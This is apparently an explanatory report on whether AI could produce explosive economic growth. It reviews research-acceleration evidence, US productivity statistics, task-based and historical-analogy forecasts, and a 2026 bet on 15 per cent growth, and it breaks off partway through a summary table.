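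For growth to stay higher, research effort has to keep growing faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI makes this possible. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once AI does a large part of research, total research effort could grow at a rate closer to AI's. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

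To reach that pace, technology would have to improve about ten times as fast, or 12 per cent a year. By the formula, research effort would need to grow by about 36 per cent a year. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown much faster than that, about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. It is less clear whether more computing can replace everything else that research needs.

If it can, growth may keep accelerating. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in everything investment can buy, now including workers, raises output by β per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates if λ ÷ φ + β is greater than 1. With λ ÷ φ at about a third, β only has to exceed about 0.68. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that research productivity has been falling sharply and that the result depends on "mammoth assumptions". The condition already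 accounts for the past fall through φ. Its weaker point is the assumption that investment can buy everything research needs.

Experiments are the most obvious exception. Benjamin Jones imagines an AI that cannot choose between its theories until people build a larger particle collider. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, where trials are slow and costly. Aghion, Jones and Jones find that such bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the production of ideas.

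### Evidence from AI research

The best current evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that the company is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

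*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the current acceleration is not explained by faster growth in the computing used for training. METR tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measure, which combines many benchmarks, gives an acceleration of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

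Part of the speed-up has another explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three of four measures and links it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. People could have invented these models without much help from AI. METR also thinks other causes were important in late 2025. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but bases this partly on evidence it could not publish.

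Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to double the rate of progress:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become about four to nine times as productive.
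3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing. By now it may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost, close to Cotra's very uncertain figure. If both figures are roughly right, research can speed up considerably despite weak links, but a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity only doubles progress.

This field suits AI because researchers can run many experiments on a computer and measure the results quickly. A chemist or a turbine designer would probably gain less from the same tenfold boost. METR also measured how well models perform on tests, rather than their effect on GDP. Its findings make faster growth in AI's abilities more believable, but people in the rest of the economy still have to put those abilities to use.

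### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas say five things all have to be true for growth to reach double digits in the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll has money on a related wager in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The conditions are:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
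4. AI-driven cyber attacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

Automating the whole economy quickly would be a sharp break with the past. Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that American businesses have recently been automating about 1.7 per cent a year of the tasks people still do. At that rate, automating 30 per cent of the remaining tasks would take about 21 years, or about 9 years at the computer industry's rate of 4 per cent. Automating 90 per cent within 15 years would require a rate of about 14 per cent. AI can spread faster than steam where firms need only new software. But physical work also needs robots, and owners may keep equipment they have already paid for, as American millers did.

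If past experience is a guide, spending on automated goods is unlikely to stay high. Moll and Imas list several things that could draw spending elsewhere, including messy jobs, services that people want from another person, and scarce physical inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu think a preference for human-made goods is unlikely to be decisive, because an AI that could replace people could do most of what customers value. They may be right about many services, but their argument doesn't apply to scarce land or minerals. Even so, the two-task example shows that growth can be very fast for a decade while spending on the automated half collapses. This requires an elasticity of about 0.5. At 0.3, automating half of the economy over ten years adds only about 3 percentage points to annual growth.

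A lack of buyers seems a less serious obstacle in the long run. All output is somebody's income, so if wages fell, the owners of machines would have more to spend or invest. But they might save the money without funding new factories, or firms might hesitate to expand while their customers were losing their jobs. Large investment booms, such as Britain's railways, do happen, but explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model would require people to invest 20 to 35 per cent of output every year, mostly in AI.

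Cyber attacks could do great damage because of weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* points out that breaking a single link can disable a whole chain, and gives hacking the financial system as an example. But an attack that permanently destroyed 10 per cent of output would lower average growth over a decade by only about 1 point. Attackers would have to destroy about 2 per cent of output every year to bring growth down from 12 per cent to single figures. If governments and firms restricted AI after an attack, the restrictions might slow growth more than the attack itself.

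The strongest recent evidence is for automated research, but it covers only AI development. Moll and Imas also go too far in treating automated research as strictly necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, once AI workers are cheap and can do every job, output grows by 30 per cent a year without further technological progress. But reaching that point within 15 years would take very rapid progress in AI and robotics, which is hard to imagine without AI doing much of the research. Fast automation and automated research are therefore likely to arrive together or not at all, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

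## What productivity statistics show about AI so far

American productivity growth has picked up since 2023, but most of the increase came from extra equipment and from firms working their people and machines harder. Very little of it appears to come from better technology. The United States is the best place to look for an early effect from AI, because it has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity.

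### The latest figures

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020. The first estimate for the quarter was 3.6 per cent, and the first estimate for the year, in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1 per cent. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, attributes the revision to a higher estimate of GDP growth, which rose from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent for a quarter in which employers added only 63,000 jobs a month.

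One strong quarter is little evidence of a trend. The Productivity Institute reported the same 4.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, but productivity growth then averaged only about 1.6 per cent a year over the next three quarters. Since the end of 2019 it has averaged 2.3 per cent, well above the 1.5 per cent of 2007–2019 but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947.

Total factor productivity (TFP) has grown more slowly. It rose 1.5 per cent in 2024 and 0.8 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau's annual figures, as reported in Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running*. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's quarterly series, *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), shows growth of 1.1 per cent for the year to mid-2026.

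### How hard people and machines are working

Suppose a factory gets a rush of orders. It runs its machines for longer each day and the staff take fewer breaks, so output per recorded hour rises by 3 per cent. Measured TFP rises too, although nobody has improved the technology. The San Francisco Fed therefore estimates changes in the intensity of work, which economists call utilisation, and subtracts them:

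adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth in utilisation

For the year to mid-2026, the adjusted figure is 1.1 − 1.5, or −0.4 per cent. American technology is unlikely to have got worse. Economists can't observe effort directly, so they infer it from other data, and any error ends up in the adjusted figure. Within that year, the annualised quarterly rate went from 2.4 per cent to −2.2 per cent. The series also stops just before the strong third quarter.

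Frey (2026) claims in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that American labour productivity grew just 0.2 per cent year on year after adjusting for how hard people and machines were worked, citing the San Francisco Fed. He almost certainly means total factor productivity (TFP), because the San Francisco Fed publishes adjusted figures for TFP but not for labour productivity. Labour productivity rose by 2.2 per cent in 2025, according to annual figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The distinction matters for AI because buying more computers can raise labour productivity without raising TFP.

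But the correction gives optimists little support. Growth of 0.2 per cent is weak even by the standards of adjusted TFP, and the latest figure is lower still. Labour productivity grew by about 2.0 per cent in the year to mid-2026 on the San Francisco Fed's figures, but subtracting the 1.5 points attributed to utilisation leaves about 0.5 per cent, which is also weak.

Averages over several years are more reliable. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compares the years since 2023 with two earlier periods.

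| Growth, % a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted TFP | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Everything else | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Growth in output per hour rose by one percentage point after 2022, as large a rise as the historical benchmark. But only 0.2 points of it came from total factor productivity (TFP). Investment and utilisation together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. Firms can keep investing for a long time, but there is a limit to how far they can raise utilisation by working their staff harder.

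Some of the rise may have nothing to do with AI. Tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from less productive industries such as construction, which raises average productivity, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an *Economist* article reprinted by The Nightly. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board staff, concludes that the causes of the pickup mostly predate the spread of generative AI and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far.

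### Building data centres and using AI

AI can add to GDP when people build data centres and again when they use them. Construction adds to growth only while spending on it is rising. If firms spend $300 billion on data centres one year and $400 billion the next, the increase adds $100 billion to GDP. If they spend $400 billion again in the third year, construction adds nothing to that year's growth.

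The White House economists calculate that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, which made GDP about 0.65 per cent higher by the middle of the year. They compare this investment boom with American railway building, which rose from 0.2 per cent of GDP in 1830 to a peak of 2.6 per cent in 1854.

They also say the figure seems to rule out the lowest published estimates of AI's effect on GDP, around 1 per cent over ten years. This doesn't follow, because those estimates concern the gains from using AI. A country could spend 2 per cent of its GDP on data centres that turned out to be worthless, and GDP would still rise while they were being built.

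Imports are a bigger problem. If an American company buys a server from Taiwan for $1 million, investment rises by $1 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP. The purchase adds nothing. In general,

net contribution = 1.3 points × (1 − share of the spending that goes on imports)

The contribution would fall to 0.65 points if half the money went abroad, and to about 0.3 if three-quarters did. The White House chapter mentions no deduction for imports. The share that went abroad is uncertain but probably large, since Asian factories make most advanced chips. The surge in America's total imports in the first half of 2025 is poor evidence about AI equipment, because many firms were stocking up on all kinds of goods before new tariffs.

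The Nightly also reports the economist Jason Furman's better-known estimate that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 per cent of American growth in that half-year. This estimate has the same problem. It does not mean that the economy would have barely grown without AI, because some of the equipment was imported, and some of the builders and money would have gone to other projects.

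AI already appears to be displacing other investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that weaker housing investment has, for now, offset the effect of the data centre surge on interest rates. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook has pointed to rising prices for chips, electricity and construction labour, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). Companies have announced about $1.5 trillion of data centre plans, so construction could support GDP for years before anyone knows how productive the data centres are.

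### Who uses AI, and where growth has risen

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with the measure used. The White House chapter reports that 78 per cent of organisations used AI in 2024, but only about 10 per cent of American firms used it to produce goods and services in September 2025, up from less than 4 per cent two years earlier. According to a tracker cited by The Nightly, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI in their jobs in November 2025, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. Adoption has kept growing quickly, but Carollo and colleagues find that most firms still use AI only lightly or not at all.

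The effect on output also depends on how much people use AI and how much it helps. Suppose the 41 per cent use it for a tenth of their working hours and get 25 per cent more done in that time. National output would then rise by 0.41 × 0.1 × 0.25, or about 1 per cent. This is a one-off rise in the level of output. Spread over three years, it would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth.

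These adoption rates aren't directly comparable with steam's. Historians measure steam by horsepower, so a mill that ran entirely on steam counts for far more than one with a small engine. In the AI surveys, a worker who asks a chatbot one question may count the same as one who uses AI all day.

Shares of income allow a rougher comparison. Steam engines accounted for about half a per cent of British national income in 1830–50, when they added 0.04 percentage points a year to growth. Carollo and colleagues say that the companies making AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. That industry is only about 2 per cent of American GDP, so these companies' share of GDP must be well below that. This leaves out some of the income from data centres and from AI tools that firms build for themselves. Even so, AI's direct share of the economy seems closer to that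 of steam in the early nineteenth century than to that of computers in the 1990s, although AI reached it in a few years.

If AI were behind the pickup in productivity, we would expect productivity growth to have risen most in the industries that use AI most. The evidence is mixed. Li finds the highest adoption in professional services, information, finance and education. Of these, only professional services contributed more to national productivity growth in 2024–25 than it had before the pandemic. But the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in information has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived.

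Both findings can be right, because they cover different periods and an industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its growth. Research by the Kansas City Fed similarly found that industries with more AI adoption had faster productivity growth between late 2023 and mid-2025, but that adoption explained only a small part of the national change. The link doesn't prove that AI caused the faster growth, since technology companies adopt new tools early and often grow quickly anyway.

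### Why the measured gains are small

One explanation is that firms may need years to reorganise around AI, as factories did with electric motors, and measured productivity can fall in the meantime (the J-curve). Executives believe they are seeing gains, and they increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). But the gains they report are larger than researchers can find in measures such as revenue, a gap the Federal Reserve attributes to delayed output (Fortune, 2026). Researchers could test the delay explanation by following individual firms for several years after they adopt AI. If it is right, early adopters should gradually become more productive than similar firms that started later, especially if they have changed how people work.

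A second possibility is that the benefits are real but missing from GDP. Someone who gets good free advice from a chatbot is better off, yet GDP may not change. Price statistics can miss improvements too. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen partly because products now include AI features. If statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they understate how much software people are getting.

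But this could explain only part of the gap. When one business sells AI to another, an error in the price mostly shifts measured productivity between them without changing the total, and any improvement in the buyer's output should still appear in GDP. Surveys that ask people how much they would pay to keep their free AI tools, and how much time the tools save them at home, would help measure the benefits that GDP misses.

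Frey's explanation is that checking AI's work is a bottleneck. AI can write a legal brief or a computer program quickly, but its mistakes can look right, so an expert has to check the work. He calls this the "verification tax". The time saved is the time people no longer spend producing a draft, minus the time they spend checking it.

Suppose a report takes an expert ten hours to write. AI drafts it almost instantly, and the expert needs four hours to check it. She is now two and a half times as productive, and a faster AI would make no difference unless it also made checking easier. If checking took eleven hours, she would be better off writing the report herself.

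Frey cites evidence that AI can either raise or lower productivity. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14 per cent on average, and by much more for beginners. Their tasks were standardised, so the answers were easy to judge. In a trial with experienced software developers working on their own projects, AI tools made them about 19 per cent slower, largely because they spent time prompting the tools, waiting for output, and reviewing and correcting it. Frey also worries that firms will hire fewer junior staff and so train fewer people who can later check AI's work.

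The argument is convincing for work where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot, but less so as a forecast for the whole economy. The developers in the trial used tools from early 2025, which have improved a great deal since then. Checking should take less time as AI systems become more reliable, and computers can do some of it, such as running tests on new code. People may not need to check everything, just as managers don't redo all of their staff's work. If Frey is right, records of working time should show that checking takes up most of the hours AI saves, and the gains should stay concentrated in work that is easy to test.

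The last explanation is that AI's effect on the economy is small. In that case, even firms that have used AI heavily for years would produce no more per hour than similar firms that have not, and better price statistics would not change the result. It is too early to expect such evidence, because few firms have used AI heavily for that long.

Labour's share of output fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau's series began in 1947. This is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers. We would expect replacement to lower the share, but the share also falls whenever output rises faster than pay, as it did that quarter.

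### Why weak early figures settle so little

In its first decades, a technology that eventually transforms growth can look the same in national statistics as one that never does. Steam added only 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points a year to British growth before 1830. No modern statistician could detect an effect that small in a TFP series that swings by more than four points within a year. Weak figures four years after the launch of ChatGPT therefore give us almost no evidence about whether AI is following steam's path or will never cause a growth break. They do count against the idea that AI has already transformed the economy.

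The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to detect changes in productivity growth early. The model sorts past decades into periods of high and low growth. On data up to the end of 2025, it gives a 57 per cent chance that the economy is in a high-growth period using labour productivity, but only 21 per cent using adjusted total factor productivity.

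The researchers then ran the model on data ending in 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. Labour productivity again gave a more optimistic result than TFP, but neither was conclusive. They take this as a reason for cautious optimism, since the mixed signals of the 1990s came before several years of fast growth. But one case cannot show how often such signals lead to a boom, and that boom did not raise the trend growth rate.

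## Forecasts of growth from AI

Current statistics are little help in predicting AI's eventual effect on growth, so forecasts depend mostly on assumptions. Published forecasts for the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of added growth a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Some forecasters add up the savings from using AI on particular tasks. Others reason from earlier technologies, model scenarios or give their own judgement.

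They also forecast different things, and a figure for TFP will usually be lower than one for GDP.

### Adding up savings on tasks

Suppose a tenth of all business costs go on writing reports, and AI makes that work 30 per cent cheaper. Total costs fall by about 3 per cent, so the economy can produce about 3 per cent more with the same resources. Task-based forecasts repeat this calculation for the whole economy. The gain is the share of tasks affected times the cost saving, or in full:

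TFP gain = share of tasks AI could do × share of those that are profitable to automate × average cost saving × labour's share of value added

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu of MIT used this formula, as did Aghion and Bunel in *AI and Growth*. Their forecasts differed by a factor of ten. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
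|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

The inputs differ by at most a factor of three, but the differences all push the result in the same direction, and the formula multiplies them. Acemoglu estimates that AI will take over 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years, while Aghion and Bunel estimate 30 per cent. The first input makes the most difference. If Aghion and Bunel had used Acemoglu's 20 per cent for it and kept their other figures, they would have got a total gain of 2.3 per cent.

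Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *Ignore the doomsayers*, estimate that AI will add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to growth, with a median of 0.68. They consider the median a lower bound because it leaves out any help AI gives in producing new ideas. The median could also be too high, because it leaves out the risk that a few dominant firms will stifle competition in AI.

The cost savings assumed in the 2024 forecasts have held up fairly well. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) draws on newer trials and assumes productivity gains that imply a current saving of about 26 to 36 per cent on each task. The estimates of the share of tasks affected have held up less well, because their sources do not cover systems that carry out long jobs on their own. Aghion and Bunel relied on ratings of what GPT-4 could do with extra software, and Acemoglu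 took his 23 per cent from a study of computer vision.

AI adoption already looks faster than Acemoglu's forecast implies. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 the tasks affected by AI made up 14 per cent of all work, and that people used AI for about a tenth of that work. Putting those figures into the formula gives a TFP gain of roughly 0.3 per cent so far, nearly half of Acemoglu's total for ten years. The one-tenth figure is a rough guess from surveys of firms, but adoption would have to slow a lot for his forecast to come true.

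Acemoglu also gave his reasons in the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, a poll of prominent economists. He wrote that applications able to raise productivity "aren't around yet" and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them. His point about slow adoption has held up better than the one about applications, which is out of date.

The OECD's estimates are higher than Acemoglu's. In 2024, its economists expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) later estimated for the OECD that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. The later range is higher partly because it is for labour productivity growth, which, unlike TFP growth, includes the effect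 of capital deepening.

Forecasts from 2023 were even higher. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 1.5 percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek.

### Reasoning from earlier technologies

Aghion and Bunel also used a different method, analogy with earlier technologies. They calculated that AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it had the same effect as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s. As they explained in a later article, the American computer boom gives a lower figure, so their range is 0.8 to 1.3 points a year for a decade.

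The computer figure is close to the roughly 0.7 percentage points a year that the boom added in the United States. The electricity figure is less certain. European countries that electrified at a similar pace had very different results, so it is unclear how much of Europe's growth in the 1920s came from electricity.

The method's result also depends on the technology and period chosen. Steam's best two decades would give 0.4 percentage points a year, while its first sixty years would give almost nothing. Aghion and Bunel chose two surges, so their range describes what AI might add if it is about to produce a similar surge.

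One argument for expecting gains from AI about now is that machine learning became prominent in the 1990s, and the gains would follow after thirty years, as with electricity. But the date depends on the starting year, and counting thirty years from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2052.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, August 2026) adds AI to a standard model of the world economy and the climate. Without AI, growth in GDP per person in the model slows to 1.8 per cent a year by 2100. If AI resembles earlier information technology, growth settles at about 2.1 per cent. If it resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1 per cent in 2100.

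Ye and colleagues chose the two AI figures as lower and upper bounds, not as predictions, and fitted the model to match them, so the model can't be evidence that AI will have either effect. They describe the upper bound as consistent with historical industrial revolutions, which is only loosely true. It adds 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, more than twice the British rise and slightly more than the whole rise at the frontier from the Middle Ages to today. But it only slightly more than doubles the growth rate, a much smaller proportional increase than Britain's.

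This kind of scaling also assumes that the whole historical rise came from technologies like AI, and that a change seen in the leading economies can happen worldwide. World growth includes catch-up growth by poorer countries, which could make 4.1 per cent easier to reach worldwide than in the leading economies.

The paper includes climate costs, which other growth forecasts usually leave out. With little climate policy, AI on the industrial scale would raise warming to 4.2°C by 2100, and the resulting costs would cancel about a quarter of its economic gains. A well-chosen carbon tax would cut that loss to about 1 per cent of the gains.

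The economist Jonathan Haskel uses a method closer to Crafts's growth accounting. MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, gives his central estimate that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. He bases this on recent investment in software, research, data and other intangible assets. One point would be more than twice steam's peak contribution, but it requires that investment to keep growing roughly as it has.

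### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic's research institute, work out the consequences of three sets of assumptions about AI in the United States. Their model starts from the task formula and adds the investment and unemployment that automation would bring. They don't assign probabilities to the three scenarios. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes one of the group, Peter McCrory, on the scenarios: "It's not like an inexorable march."

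| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
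| *Results* | | | |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

For the substantial scenario, the task formula gives

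0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or a TFP gain of about 3 per cent. (The 0.6 is labour's share of income, and 0.45 is the productivity gain of 57 per cent in logarithms.) GDP rises by 8.3 per cent, much more than TFP, because firms need extra capital to do the work that people used to do.

In the modest scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI adds 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2030, about as much as steam did at its peak. The substantial scenario adds 3.4 points, and the paper describes its impact as bigger than that of the internet or the railroad. This understates the difference from railways, which never added more than about 0.3 points a year in Britain, according to Crafts's accounts.

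The extreme scenario requires 56 per cent more capital by 2030 than an economy without AI would have. Capital in the model is normally worth 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra is worth about two years of GDP. Investors would have to add nearly all of it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, at a rate of roughly half of GDP a year on top of ordinary investment. Some of the money could come from abroad. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of normal saving would provide, arguing that firms can build computing capacity quickly and raise money for it worldwide. That may be reasonable for the substantial scenario, where the extra capital is worth about half a year of GDP, but it is hard to believe for the extreme one.

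In other ways the model is conservative. It leaves out robots and gives AI very little effect on research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would otherwise be. Korinek and colleagues describe this as a likely lower bound, because their model omits some of the ways better research could lead to more automation. The growth of 15.4 per cent therefore comes almost entirely from automating office work.

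They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and put the median answers into the model. The result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP about 8 per cent higher in 2030. But the answers varied widely, with about 30 per cent expecting AI to save no time on tasks suited to it and 49 per cent expecting it to at least halve the time.

### What forecasters expect

The highest forecasts come from people who work or have worked at AI companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more in the decade ahead. Moll and Imas quote both, along with Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic who advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

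Moll and Imas read Douglas's phrase as growth of 100 per cent a year. It could also mean two doublings over the whole decade, which would take growth of only about 15 per cent a year, the top of Amodei's range.

Moll and Imas's own baseline is 4 to 5 per cent. They stress that it is not a forecast, and they do not derive it from a model. It is also not based on doubts about the technology. They think the higher numbers come from people in AI who see rapid change in their own work and assume the rest of the economy will follow. The economist Gad Levanon expects slightly less than their baseline, 3 to 4 per cent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

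In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked four groups about the American economy. The groups were 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave an overall forecast, then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

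| Median forecast of GDP growth, % a year | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Economists thought rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to growth, the same as the historical benchmark, and gave such progress a 14 per cent chance. Even the AI experts' median forecast is far below what Amodei expects, though they typically gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 9.3 per cent in the rapid scenario.

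The economists forecast less growth than standard growth models, which predict explosive growth when machines can do nearly everything. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists pointed out that firms had needed decades to benefit from electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, shortages of energy and chips, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed economy. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, so output per worker would grow faster than GDP.

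Only about 3 per cent of the experts invited completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting the answers made little difference. The survey closed in February 2026, so the 14 per cent figure doesn't reflect progress in AI since then.

Karger and colleagues conclude from their survey that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued that they disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. The survey doesn't fully settle the question, because its scenarios describe AI only in 2030. Two people who assume rapid progress by then may still expect very different AI in 2045, and in the survey that would count as a disagreement about economics.

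### The bet on 15 per cent

In August 2026 five people bet money on whether explosive economic growth will come soon. Under the terms in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, one side wins if, by the end of 2033, real US GDP per person has risen by at least 15 per cent within a year.

| Betting on fast growth | Stake | Betting against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
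| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The test compares income in each quarter, up to the last quarter of 2033, with the highest quarterly income from at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession therefore counts only if it takes income 15 per cent above the old peak. The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the population includes only humans, even if official statistics later count AI systems too.

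The bet ends as soon as a published quarter qualifies. If the first figure for a quarter is between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, the parties wait for the Bureau's third estimate. If no quarter has qualified when the Bureau publishes its first figure for the last quarter of 2033, the other side wins. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and if MacAskill wins, Moll's money goes to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks. No one holds the money in the meantime.

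In November, EconoTimes reported the bet's stakes as $80,000 against $20,000 for Moll, and named Dwarkesh Patel and Robin Hanson as supporters of the two sides. Neither man appears in the August document, so EconoTimes may have been describing a later addition.

At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if the chance of fast growth is 20 per cent. The odds give only a rough idea of what the bettors believe. Moll may think the chance is 15 per cent or 1 per cent, and would have reason to accept the bet in either case.

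The bet also depends on growth in a single year. The fast-growth side would win if American income per person grew by 15 per cent in one year and then stagnated, but would lose if it grew by 12 per cent every year from 2027 to 2033, more than doubling. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth per person would just reach the threshold in the year to 2030.

Bryan Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 per cent in any year before 2043. He also wins if world energy use does the same, so he could win without the economy growing that fast.

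### Fast years and a lasting break

The next table compares the main forecasts with the historical benchmark of about one percentage point of added annual growth. For forecasts of total growth, the table subtracts 2 percentage points, roughly the American growth rate without AI.

| Forecast | Made in | Horizon | Measure | Added points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task-based** | | | | |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 10 years | TFP | 0.07 |
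| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | 10 years | TFP | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | 2025 | 10 years | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
| **Earlier technologies and investment** | | | | |
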